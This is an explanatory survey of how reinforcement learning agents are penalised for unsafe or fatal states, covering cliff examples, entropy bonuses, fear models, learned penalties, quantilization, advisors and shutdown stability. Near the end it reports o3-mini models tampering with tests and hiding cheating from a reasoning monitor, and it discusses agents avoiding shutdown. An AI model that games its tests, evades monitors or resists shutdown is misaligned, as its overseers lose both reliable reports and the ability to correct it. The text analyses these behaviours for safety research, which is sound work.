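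The example compares two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Under both, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but acts at random one time in ten to explore. After each move, it adjusts its estimate for that action towards the reward plus the value of what comes next. For that next value, Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while SARSA uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random.

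Q-learning learns the path along the edge, while SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Massiani and colleagues cite this result as an early sign that random actions during training can lead to more robust behaviour.

With four possible moves, an agent that explores a tenth of the time has a 0.025 probability of accidentally stepping towards the cliff on each move. Along ten squares of cliff edge, this adds up to a 22% chance of falling, or an expected penalty of about 22. Moving one row up adds only two steps and makes a fall very unlikely. SARSA's estimates account for the penalties that exploration causes, so a penalty of about 10 would be enough to move its path away from the edge.

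No penalty, however large, has this effect on Q-learning, because Q-learning estimates the returns of an agent that never explores, and such an agent can walk along the edge without falling. With a penalty of 10,000, Q-learning would still settle on the same path, and the agent would fall just as often while exploring.

In a simulator, those falls are harmless. The designer can turn exploration off after training and keep the shorter path, which is safe as long as nothing disturbs the agent. On a real robot, SARSA's path is better during training. If exploration fades gradually to zero, SARSA also learns the path along the edge.

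### Rare accidents make noisy lessons

Suppose a learner in the three-choice example keeps a running estimate of the detour's value and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. After discounting, a successful trip is worth 8.1 and a fatal one is worth −0.81p, where p is the penalty. The detour is optimal at penalties of both 20 and 100, with values of about 6.9 and 3.6 respectively.

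Suppose the estimate is exactly right and the next trip is fatal. At p = 20, the estimate drops to about 4.6, which is still better than going direct (4) or staying put (1). At p = 100, it drops to about −4.8, so the agent prefers to stay put and takes the detour only when it explores. It needs six successful trips to correct the estimate. If it picks one of the three options at random in a tenth of its episodes, those six trips take about 180 episodes, and there is a 26% chance that at least one of them is fatal and lowers the estimate again.

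The agent at p = 100 is over-cautious, even though the penalty is well below 165, the level at which staying put becomes optimal. A smaller learning rate would reduce the overreaction, but it would also slow down the rest of the agent's learning.

The agent can also make the opposite mistake and overvalue the detour. After taking the detour 20 times, it has a 36% chance of never having died there. Until it dies there, a penalty of any size has no effect on its estimate.

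A large penalty also makes it harder to learn things unrelated to safety. Raising p from 20 to 100 makes the outcomes of the detour 3.7 times as variable. The agent then needs about 13 times as many trips to find out which of two equally dangerous detours has the higher task return.

### Agents that act at random on purpose

Some popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, reward the agent for choosing actions more randomly. At each step, the agent receives a bonus of α times the entropy of its action probabilities, where α is called the temperature. Entropy measures how random a choice is, and it equals ln k when k actions are equally likely. The best policy under this objective takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value including future bonuses.

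With two actions, the unsafe one has a probability of

1/(1 + exp(Δ/α))

where Δ is the difference between the two values. At a temperature of 1 and a difference of 5, this is about 0.0067. That looks small, but an agent that faces the same choice 100 times has a 49% chance of taking the unsafe action at least once.

| Value difference Δ | Temperature α | Chance of the unsafe action, per choice | Chance of taking it at least once in 100 choices |
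| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 0.67% | 49% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0045% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67% | 49% |
| 10 | 5 | 12% | almost 100% |

No finite penalty brings this probability to zero, but a larger one reduces it quickly. If the unsafe action is immediately fatal, increasing the penalty by α divides the probability by about 2.7. If the action kills the agent N steps later, the same reduction requires increasing the penalty by α/γᴺ.

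Massiani and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2025 for deterministic transitions. They call a policy δ-safe if, in every viable state, it gives each action that leaves the viability kernel a probability of at most δ. For any δ above zero, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe. A large enough penalty also brings the policy as close as the designer likes to the best entropy-regularised policy that never leaves the kernel.

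A designer can then remove the remaining risk by having the deployed agent take the most probable action in each state. With four actions, at least one must have a probability of 25% or more, so once every unsafe action is below 25%, the most probable action is safe.

This policy is usually more cautious than the optimal policy without entropy. Next to a cliff, only three of the four moves are safe, so a safe agent can collect a bonus of at most α ln 3 there, compared with α ln 4 in the open. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its distance even if it would never step off the cliff. On a small version of the cliff grid, Massiani and colleagues found that raising the temperature moved the most probable path further from the cliff and made it longer.

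They also found that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty, because the bonus for randomness eventually outweighs the expected penalty for falling. Raising the temperature makes the random policy more likely to fail, but it also makes the most probable path safer against disturbances as long as the penalty is large enough. A designer who raises the temperature therefore has to raise the penalty too.

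The second effect was tested on two simulated robots. They were trained without disturbances, then deployed using their most probable actions with random noise added. The test measured how often each robot avoided failure over 100 episodes at each temperature.

The first robot was a pendulum that started upright. Its reward encouraged it to lean at 40°, which is too far for its motor to hold, and it received a penalty of 90 for going beyond 90°. Every trained agent leaned towards the target but stopped before the point where the motor could no longer prevent a fall. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and coped with much stronger noise.

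The second was a one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling over. Higher temperatures again made it more robust, but slower. At high temperatures, training sometimes produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy. Massiani and colleagues remark that this is arguably the most robust behaviour, although it fails at the task. Standing still here corresponds to staying put in the three-choice example.

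### When the network forgets

A neural network may lose what it has learned about a fatal state while the agent stays away from that state, whereas a table of values keeps its entry. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They used deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network and usually train it on a store of recent experiences.

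As the agent learns to avoid a fatal state, its new experiences no longer include that state. The old accidents eventually drop out of the stored experiences it trains on, and the network's estimates for nearby states drift. The agent can then return and have another accident. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians periodically to remember not to. Keeping every experience doesn't solve the problem, because accidents become a tiny fraction of the training data. A larger penalty doesn't help either, because the network is no longer training on the examples that contain it.

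Their remedy was a second network, called the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state leads to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm adds the last few states before it to a list of danger states and the earlier ones to a list of safe states. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from both lists. Because catastrophes are rare, the algorithm can keep every danger state, so the fear model doesn't forget them. The agent then subtracts λF from its estimate of an action's value, where F is the predicted probability of catastrophe in the next state and λ is a "fear factor".

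Like a penalty on doomed states, the fear model penalizes the agent early, so a smaller penalty is enough. But it also penalizes some states that were still viable just before an accident.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the fear penalty reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy is in the danger zone for at most a fraction ε of the time, an agent trained with a perfect fear model loses at most λε of average reward. With λ = 2 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.02. The bound holds because the original optimal policy would lose at most λε to the penalty, and the best policy under the penalty must do at least that well. A second theorem covers imperfect fear models and shows that the loss from their errors shrinks as they are trained on more examples.

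The assumption about ε is strong, since a car in city traffic spends much of its time a few seconds from a possible collision. With ε = 30% and λ = 2, the bound allows a loss of 0.6, more than half of the largest possible reward. The theorem also bounds only the loss of return, not the number of catastrophes that remain.

In the experiments, ordinary deep Q-networks kept returning to fatal states even in a toy problem with one dimension and two actions. Agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely on the toy problems. Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised scores in *Seaquest* and *Asteroids*, and reduced the number of lives lost in *Asteroids*. The improvement was largest in *Freeway*.

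Thomas and colleagues tackled the same problem by letting the agent have many of its accidents in simulation. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and refits it after every episode. It repeatedly simulates the next ten steps from states the agent has actually visited and trains the agent on the results. A simulated fall carries the full penalty but damages nothing, and the algorithm can keep generating simulated falls after real ones have stopped.

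The algorithm also sets the penalty itself. After every episode, it recomputes C from the lowest and highest rewards observed so far. With a lookahead of ten steps and γ = 0.99, the factor 1/γᴴ is about 1.11, so the penalty per step stays close to the size of the ordinary rewards.

Two of their practical choices depart from the theory. Their theorem assumes the worst next state, but planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore, so they train several models and average over them. Looking further ahead should help the agent recognise doomed states, but errors in the simulation accumulate with every step. They tried looking five and ten steps ahead, and ten worked slightly better.

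The algorithm was tested on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid), with five training runs each. An episode ended when the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. The reported returns were similar to those of several methods that learn without a model, including Lagrangian ones, with far fewer total violations during training. The model, rather than the penalty, may explain some of this reduction, since an agent that practises in simulation needs less real experience and so has fewer chances to fall.

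### An agent that sets its own penalty

In 2023, Nangue Tasse and colleagues proposed a simpler way to choose the penalty during training, which needs no model of the environment. Instead of measuring the diameter and controllability that define their Minmax penalty, their algorithm sets controllability to 1 and uses the agent's own value estimates for the rest. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards and state values it has encountered, all starting at zero. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with

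R̄ = min(R_min, V_min − V_max)

The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same.

The three-choice example shows the effect of leaving out controllability. In a version without discounting, the detour has a task return of 9.5, and a safe exit worth 1 replaces staying put. Once the agent has reached the goal, V_max is 10 and V_min stays near zero, so the penalty is about 10. The detour is then worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, and the agent takes it despite a 5% chance of death. It would choose the safe exit only if the penalty were above 170. Dividing by controllability would have raised the penalty far enough, because the detour and the exit differ so little in risk.

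Accidents correct the penalty only if some state's value falls below the lowest one recorded. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect this correction in random environments, since each accident lowers the value estimates, but in this example the states on the detour keep values of about 9.

In a state where every action is fatal, by contrast, the value moves towards the penalty. This lowers V_min, so the penalty grows with every visit until the agent stops going there. Neither V_min nor V_max ever moves back, so a temporary error in the value estimates can also enlarge the penalty permanently.

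The first experiment used a small grid with a wall, a goal worth 1 and a square of lava next to the start. Each step gave a reward of −0.1, and a random action replaced the agent's choice with probability 0.25. Q-learning agents trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results were averaged over 70 runs. Besides the learned penalty, the experiment tested fixed rewards between −5 and 0 for entering the lava.

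Agents trained with small penalties learned unsafe policies that ended the episode early in the lava, while those trained with large penalties took longer to converge. The learned penalty balanced failure rate and learning time well. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues removed the random actions, a fairly small penalty was enough. When they raised the probability of a random action to 0.5, the learned penalty grew, but more agents still fell into the lava, as one would expect when they start next to it and often can't control where they go. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported in 2024 that the agent learns either the short path or the long one, depending on the amount of noise.

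Every penalty above the threshold gives the same optimal policy, but learning converges more slowly when the penalty is larger. This is because the agent has larger errors to correct and reacts more strongly to single accidents, as in the detour example.

Their main experiment used a harder version of a task from OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated navigation problems. A simple robot steers towards a goal among obstacles, with sensors that measure the distance to nearby objects. The goal moves whenever the robot reaches it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared four algorithms over ten runs each:

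- TRPO, a standard algorithm that makes small, controlled changes to the policy
- TRPO with the learned penalty
- TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier
- constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep each update within the limit on cost

For the last two they set the limit to zero, which worked best among the limits they tried.

The three algorithms without the learned penalty reached high returns but often crashed. They learned to collect rewards quickly on short, risky trips. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. It also lowered the return, partly because the robot earned rewards for moving towards the goal and took longer routes to get there. On a second task, with a single large pillar in the way, random actions made little difference to the failure rate or the return.

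This is good evidence that a penalty of −1 was too small for the task. It is weaker evidence that the learned penalty is the right size, because the experiment didn't include larger fixed penalties, such as −5 or −20. The lava grid experiment did, but on a much easier problem. The number of runs is also uncertain, because the paper gives ten for the main experiment, while the code that Nangue Tasse and colleagues published lists three random seeds for the paper's experiments.

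The 2026 version keeps the algorithm almost unchanged. Nangue Tasse and colleagues emphasise that it works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings for the designer to tune. They again report that agents learn safe policies in complex continuous control tasks.

### Penalising excess risk gradually

Two recent methods penalize risk relative to a limit, rather than every accident. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most such penalties start only after the agent has broken the limit. Training can then become unstable near the limit, because the agent has no reason to stay away from it until a strong penalty suddenly applies.

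Their method takes effect before the agent reaches the limit. If x is the agent's expected cost minus the limit, the penalty is ηx when x is positive and ηα(exp(x/α) − 1) when x is negative, where η is the size of the penalty and α is a different setting from the temperature above. The penalty is negative below the limit, so the agent earns a small reward for staying under the limit. This reward levels off as the agent becomes safer. They argue that if it kept growing at the same rate, it could outweigh the task and make the agent too cautious to ever reach its goal.

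The method does not always solve the original constrained problem when η is at least as large as the matching Lagrange multiplier, although the paper states that it does. The three-choice example is a counterexample. With a limit of 0.1 on discounted risk, the multiplier is 1.91 and the best policy goes direct 37% of the time. With η = 4 and α = 1, the reward for staying under the limit is worth more than the extra task return, so the agent always takes the detour and incurs less than half of the allowed risk. With α = 0.01, the reward levels off much sooner, and the agent goes direct about 33% of the time, with a risk of 0.093.

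A second theorem by Hazra and colleagues allows for an error of this kind, which grows with both η and α. Some loss of return may be acceptable in exchange for stable training. The researchers tested the method against eight others, including CPO and Lagrangian methods, on tasks such as simulated robots with speed limits, and report a better balance between return and safety.

In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) study an agent that has no task reward and tries to visit as wide a variety of states and actions as possible while keeping within a limit, for instance on total cost. They apply a squared penalty to any excess over the limit. They prove that the final policy of a training run is close to optimal and close to meeting the limit. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the average over all the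 policies in the run, so some policies could exceed the limit as long as others stayed far enough below it. The proof requires only that some policy meets the limit, even if only exactly.

It is hard to choose the size of a squared penalty. In the three-choice example, a penalty of (c/2)(ρ − 0.1)² leaves a violation of 1.91/c, so a larger c gives a safer result. But a larger c also makes the objective more sharply curved, so a learner that follows the gradient has to take smaller steps to avoid overshooting.

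Suppose the agent adjusts q, its probability of going direct, starting from zero. The curvature is about 0.025c. With a step size of one divided by the curvature, the agent needs about 3 updates to reach the limit at c = 100 and about 31 at c = 1000, so making the violation ten times smaller takes about ten times as many updates.

Wolf and colleagues' analysis gives a way to choose the size that accounts for this sharpness. In grid world tests, they found their method robust to both the choice of penalty and noise in the gradient. It also worked on two continuous control tasks, which their theory doesn't cover.

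### Why experiments disagree about penalties and limits

With Safety Gym, a collection of tasks, OpenAI argues for limiting how often an agent does something unsafe instead of setting a fixed penalty for it. Its example is a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well, the car may do best by driving recklessly. OpenAI therefore recommends choosing an acceptable collision rate and raising the fine until the agent meets it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on a Safety Gym task, where the agents trained with limits crashed far more often than the one trained with a penalty.

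Much of this disagreement comes from a difference between the tasks. In the original version, the robot can hit a hazard and carry on, and experimenters commonly allow a total cost of 25 per episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues criticised that practice in 2024 because such a limit doesn't require the agent to make failure as unlikely as possible. In their own version, the first collision ends the episode. They still ran the constrained algorithms with a limit of 25, but the total cost can't come near 25 before the episode ends, so the limit has no effect.

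The comparison at a limit of zero is fairer, but it effectively compares two penalties rather than a penalty and a limit. Risk can't be below zero, so with a limit of zero a Lagrangian method can never lower its multiplier. The multiplier then acts as a penalty that grows with each accident, as the Minmax penalty may also do. The two methods differ mainly in how quickly the penalty reaches a useful size, which for the Lagrangian method depends on its step size and the length of training.

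Researchers also count failures differently. Thomas and colleagues add up every violation during training, while Massiani and colleagues test only the finished policy. The choice matters a lot in the cliff example, where Q-learning falls often during training but never afterwards if exploration is turned off.

Hazra and colleagues criticise Lagrangian methods for oscillating and being sensitive to their settings. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods without a multiplier can converge faster and have fewer settings to tune. In experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, however, the fixed penalty was hard to tune. Both complaints can be true, because a squared or gradually increasing penalty on excess risk is a different method from a fixed penalty on every violation.

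In nearly all of these studies, the people running the comparison had also invented one of the methods in it, so they had more reason to tune their own method well than to search for the best fixed penalty. A comparison that gave each method the same amount of tuning, on tasks with both fatal and recoverable accidents, would be better evidence than another benchmark win.

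## What follows when the designer does not know the dangers exactly?

In the three-choice example, staying put becomes the best choice once the penalty exceeds about 165. Suppose a designer works this out and sets the penalty at 200 to leave a margin. The calculation is only right if the designer has listed the unsafe states correctly and knows the transition probabilities and the task rewards. The table shows what happens when one of these is wrong. (The two risky routes here end in different fatal states, so the designer can forget one and remember the other.)

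| Mistake | Staying put at p = 200 | Detour at p = 200 | Penalty needed to make the agent stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | −0.41 | About 165 |
| The detour's fatal state is missing from the list | 1 | 7.70 | No penalty is enough |
| The place where the agent waits is wrongly listed as fatal | −199 | −0.41 | No penalty is enough |
| The detour kills 1% of the time instead of 5% | 1 | 6.40 | About 867 |
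| The goal pays 100 instead of 10 | 1 | 68.85 | About 1,875 |

Each of the four mistakes makes the agent take the detour. A larger penalty corrects the last two but not the first two.

### Mistakes in the list

If the list of penalized states omits the detour's fatal state, the detour is worth 7.695 for any p. The penalty still helps, because the agent gives up the direct route once p exceeds about 1.5. Raising p further has no effect on the remaining 5% chance of death.

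Listing a safe state as fatal can be just as dangerous. If the designer wrongly lists the waiting place, an agent that stays there is certain to incur the penalty, while one that takes the detour incurs it only 5% of the time. The agent therefore leaves the only safe place it has, and a larger penalty gives it more reason to leave.

Listing every doubtful state is safer than leaving gaps if the list includes every real hazard and some policy avoids everything on it. A large enough penalty then keeps the agent away from the real hazards, though the agent gives up some task return. If no policy avoids the whole list, the agent minimises its discounted risk of entering *any* listed state, and an imaginary danger counts as much as a real one.

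One remedy is to scale the penalty by the probability that the state is fatal. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 1% chance that the waiting place is fatal and sets the penalty for entering it at 0.01p. Staying is then worth 1 − 0.01p, and the agent stays once p exceeds about 220. If the designer instead thinks the chance is 5%, the agent takes the detour at any large penalty, because the discounted risk on the detour is only 4.05%. That may well be the right decision, given what the designer believes.

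### Mistakes in the probabilities and rewards

If the detour is less dangerous than the designer thinks, the agent needs a larger penalty to avoid it, since it receives the penalty less often. The threshold rises from 165 at a 5% risk of death to 867 at 1% and about 8,755 at 0.1%. If the detour is more dangerous than the designer thinks, the penalty is larger than necessary, since the threshold at a 10% risk is only about 78.

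These figures assume that the agent knows the true probabilities and that the designer's mistake affects only the choice of penalty. An agent that plans with the designer's faulty model is worse off. If that model gives the detour no risk, the agent multiplies the penalty by zero and takes the detour at any p.

Errors in the task rewards are easier to deal with. If no reward is wrong by more than e, the return of any policy is wrong by at most e/(1 − γ), and the difference in return between two policies is wrong by at most twice that, which is 20e at γ = 0.9. With a penalty of 200, staying put has a return about 1.4 higher than the detour, so the agent stays put even if every reward is wrong by up to 0.07. If the errors are larger, a larger penalty restores the margin. But it doesn't make the agent better at its task, and an agent rewarded for the wrong goal will still safely pursue that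 goal.

### When the penalty itself is unknown

A designer who can't list the hazards may still trust the behaviour of someone, such as an experienced human operator. The designer can then use quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the things the operator might do, instead of taking the option with the highest score. No option is then more than ten times as likely as it was under the operator, so the expected harm is at most ten times the operator's, whatever the harm turns out to be.

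Quantilal control applies this to MDPs by treating the penalty as unknown. Each action a in each state s has a penalty c(s, a) ≥ 0, and the designer knows only that the expected discounted total penalty under the trusted policy σ is at most B. The agent chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable penalties consistent with this bound.

The occupancy measure x, which counts discounted visits to each state and action, again makes the problem manageable. The expected penalty of a policy π is the sum of c(s, a)·x^π(s, a), and the designer's knowledge is that the same sum with x^σ is at most B. The least favourable penalty puts the whole of B on the state and action whose visits π has increased by the largest factor. If that factor is k, the expected penalty is kB. The agent therefore maximises

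G^π − kB, where k is the largest value of x^π(s, a)/x^σ(s, a)

This is a linear programme with k as an extra variable, so it isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, though it usually has to randomise between actions.

In the three-choice example, suppose the operator goes direct 10% of the time, takes the detour 30% of the time and stays put the rest of the time. The designer does not know which choices are dangerous but believes that the operator's expected penalty is at most 1.

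| Policy | Task return G | Factor k | Guaranteed value G − k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the operator | 3.71 | 1 | 2.71 |
| Direct 25%, detour 75% | 7.77 | 2.5 | 5.27 |
| Always direct | 8 | 10 | −2 |

The second policy is the best available. It more than doubles the return, and its real failure probability is 8.75%, 2.5 times the operator's 3.5%. The agent needed no information about where the danger was. If the operator's expected penalty could be as high as 3, copying the operator would be best.

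A drawback is that the agent may be several times as dangerous as the operator it learned from. It also never takes an action that the operator never takes, because k would then be infinite, so it can't find a safe route that nobody has tried. Someone also still has to choose B correctly.

The method also assumes that harm is a sum of penalties for individual actions in individual states. Suppose an operator chooses between two buttons at random 100 times, and the agent always presses the first. The agent is only twice as likely as the operator to make each press, so k = 2, but it is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to produce the complete sequence. If the harm depends on the sequence, the state has to record the earlier presses, and k becomes enormous.

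### Asking an advisor

A learning agent can't rely on a penalty to avoid a catastrophe, because it may first receive the penalty when the catastrophe happens. Copying a trusted person doesn't help much if that person can't prevent the catastrophe. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to a human advisor and learn from what the advisor does, so it doesn't have to discover every fatal action for itself.

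An early version of the theory required an advisor who never loses any long-term value. This is unrealistic when a catastrophe could happen at any time, because each step of delay then loses some value. A later version divides states into safe (the threat is over), dangerous (the threat is still present), and corrupt (things have already gone wrong). The advisor has to avoid all long-term losses only in safe states. In dangerous states, the advisor may have a small probability δ of causing disaster at each step, as long as it sometimes takes the right action.

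Suppose the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to enter a binary code of n digits and confirm it. Confirming a wrong code is fatal, and each step of delay is fatal with probability δ. The advisor types and deletes digits at random, not knowing the code, but would recognise it on the screen. If n = 30 and δ = 1/30⁵, or about one in 24 million, someone who knew the code would need 31 steps and would fail about once in 800,000 attempts. The advisor would need on the order of a billion steps searching alone, and would almost certainly fail.

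The agent has a short list of candidate codes, one of which is correct. It can type a candidate and leave the decision to confirm it to the advisor, so the two of them succeed where the advisor alone would not. The theorem bounds how much worse the agent does than a policy that knows the environment from the start. When δ is much larger than 1 − γ, and the best policy needs far fewer than 1/(1 − γ) steps on average to end the threat, the loss is at most of order

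δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4)

where τ is that average number of steps and values lie between 0 and 1.

In the code example, if 1 − γ shrinks as 1/n⁶, this bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Even if the constant in front were 1, n would have to reach 10,000 before the bound fell to 10%. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of candidate environments, including the true one. So it shows that an agent can learn to prevent a catastrophe that its advisor can't, but it is far from a practical guarantee.

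### Small errors in a language model's reward

Developers often train language models on rewards that are known to be inexact, such as another model's estimate of what people prefer. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the optimal policy responds to small errors in such rewards. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one).

Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than e, no optimal Q-value changes by more than e/(1 − γ). But where two actions tie for optimal, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either one the only optimal action. To show this, Xu adds a small amount ε to the Q-value of one of the tied actions and works backwards through the Bellman equation to find the rewards that produce the new values. These rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ)ε.

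If there are no ties for any nearby reward function, the policy is continuous. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so as the reward changes, a deterministic policy stays exactly the same until it switches to a different token. Xu instead takes continuity to mean that small adjustments to the reward lead to minor changes in the text.

Ties are likely when the reward depends only on the final answer, because many different lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, removes the jumps. With a temperature of α, changing every reward by at most e moves at most

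e / [2α(1 − γ)]

of the probability in any state from some actions to others. At α = 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 moves at most 5%. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 50%, and at α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 the formula gives 500%, which is no limit at all.

As Xu describes, developers commonly penalise a language model for departing from the model they started with. The optimal policy then has the same smooth form as with an entropy bonus, weighted by the original model's probabilities, and the same proof shows that it is continuous. The jump theorem therefore does not apply to models trained this way, and the theory predicts changes that may be very steep but are still continuous.

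Xu mostly reinterprets earlier experiments as evidence. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to write code under a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. They learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. A follow-up added a penalty when a monitor detected plans to cheat in the model's written reasoning. The model then passed the tests honestly more often, but when it cheated, the monitor almost never detected it.

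Xu interprets this as a jump from one strategy to another, but concedes that nobody knows how large the change in reward was. Showing a jump would require raising the penalty in small steps and finding a sudden change in behaviour at one of them, and the experiment compared only two reward functions. It is better evidence of a gap in the list of unsafe states. The penalty applied only to cheating that the monitor caught, so hidden cheating had no penalty, much like the detour when its fatal state is missing from the list.

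In another of Xu's examples, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all of the user's instructions fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Xu proves that a policy can be optimal for an incomplete reward and worse than necessary for the complete one, which also fits these results without invoking discontinuity.

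Xu's own experiment comes closer to testing the theory. Xu trained a large model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. A second model, trained the same way except for a slightly modified safety reward, had substantially different scores on a range of safety and values tests. A third, trained with the original rewards but about 200 fewer ambiguous prompts, also had different scores.

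These results show that training can be sensitive to small changes in its setup, but they don't establish that ties are the reason. The experiment compares individual trained models, and Xu acknowledges that noise in training also makes runs differ. Repeated runs with the same reward would show how much of the shift is due to noise.

### Would an agent that shuts down in testing still do so later?

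An agent can't leave a shutdown state, just as it can't leave a fatal one, but the designer wants it to reach the shutdown state. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also shut down in a slightly different one. They treat avoiding shutdown as a basic form of power-seeking, since an agent that has shut down can't do anything.

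Their first theorem is about agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. If every policy whose value is within ε of optimal in every state shuts down within N steps on average, then after a small enough change to the environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. The change may affect the rewards, the transitions and the number of states. Two states count as similar if the same actions give similar rewards in both and lead to similar states.

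The margin ε guards against small changes in the rewards, which is also why a careful designer sets a penalty well above its threshold. If the optimal policy shut down but a policy worth almost as much did not, a tiny change in the rewards could make the second policy worth more.

The theorem also requires that no other state in the new environment closely resemble shutdown. Gunter and colleagues show why with an example they call "playing dead". They add a state in which the agent can do nothing forever, as in shutdown, or take an action with a tiny reward δ and a probability δ of waking up. With δ = 0.001, an agent that keeps trying wakes after 1,000 steps on average and carries on. Because δ is small, the new environment is very close to the old one, yet near-optimal agents never reach true shutdown.

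The agent has little to do with this problem, although the name suggests a cunning one. In the construction, every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the lookalike state, so no policy could reach true shutdown. The designer therefore has to check that a state meant to be permanent really is.

A second theorem covers agents with a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, whether or not the policy is optimal for anything. It limits how quickly the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. With a single shutdown state, the limit for small changes is

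1/(1 − λ) · [1 + 1/(1 − λ)]

per unit of change. Here λ is a number below 1 that is higher when the agent tends to take longer to shut down. The limit is 110 at λ = 0.9 and 10,100 at λ = 0.99. The measure of change adds up the changes to all the transition probabilities, so altering 1,000 of them by 0.0001 each counts as 0.1. At λ = 0.9, the formula would then allow the probability of shutdown to fall by 11, which is meaningless for a probability. Gunter and colleagues say themselves that their bounds may be too weak for realistic changes. They add that a more capable model will be better at telling testing from deployment, which makes the two environments less similar from the model's point of view.

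The probability of shutdown can suddenly rise but not suddenly fall. Any agent with a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step is certain to shut down eventually, but Gunter and colleagues point out that nobody would consider this an adequate safety measure. Their definition also allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, and do harm in the meantime, as long as it eventually shuts down.

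The same asymmetry is harmful when the unsafe states are fatal. Suppose that staying put in the three-choice example has a one-in-a-million chance of death per step, but the designer assumed it had none. The discounted risk is only about 0.00001, so the agent still begins to prefer staying put to the detour at a penalty of about 165. But an agent that stays put forever is certain to die eventually, compared with a 5% chance on the detour. Raising the penalty further will not reverse the choice, because discounting gives such a late death almost no weight.

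### Penalties that designers have chosen

Published reward functions show the trade-offs that designers make, sometimes unintentionally. One that Xu discusses trains a language model to reason at a requested length. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.0003 for each token by which it misses the target. For small misses, this penalty is what Xu calls it, a tie-breaker between equally correct answers, but a correct answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. This may seldom matter, because in the experiments the model learned to control its length without losing accuracy.

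The safety penalty in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) raises more serious questions. The paper describes a system trained for conversations with people in distress. A reinforcement learning agent chose among ten counselling strategies, including crisis intervention. Human experts had labelled each message as low, medium or high risk. The agent received a reward of 4 for intervening when the risk was high, −1 for failing to do so and −2 for intervening when there was no risk.

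The penalty for missing a person at risk of suicide is thus half the penalty for a false alarm. The bonus of 4 for correctly intervening makes up for this, because the agent's choice depends on the gap of 5 between intervening and not intervening when the person is at risk. But suppose the agent thinks a message is high-risk with probability q and otherwise carries no risk. Counting only the safety rewards, intervening is worth 4q − 2(1 − q) and not intervening is worth −q, so the agent intervenes only when q exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, and would ignore a one-in-four chance that someone was in danger.

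The agent never faced this choice in training, because it could see the experts' label. It still chose crisis intervention for only 80.7% of the 938 high-risk messages in a test set, missing about 181. It also intervened on about 3% of normal messages. Exploration may explain some of the missed high-risk cases. The agent gave crisis intervention the highest value in 90.8% of the high-risk cases, but if it acted at random one time in ten, as it did at the end of training, it would choose crisis intervention in about 83% of them.

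Zhong and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses actions with probabilities based on the actions' values will almost always intervene if the penalty for not intervening is large enough. They present this result as motivation for their design and explicitly say they offer no guarantee, because their penalties are finite and their agent explores.

They then used the agent's choices to help create training examples for a language model, which had to judge the risk itself. Depending on the underlying model, the trained model missed or misclassified 20% to 41% of high-risk cases. In a version trained without the safety reward, the figure rose from 31% to 64%. This suggests that the safety reward helped considerably, but the test removed the bonus and both penalties together, so it doesn't show what the penalties contributed.

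Raising the penalty for a missed case would make an uncertain agent more careful. With a penalty of 10 instead of 1, it would intervene when q exceeded 12.5%, and with a penalty of 100, when q exceeded about 2%. Each increase would also cause more false alarms. A higher penalty would not help a person whose message the system had taken to be harmless.
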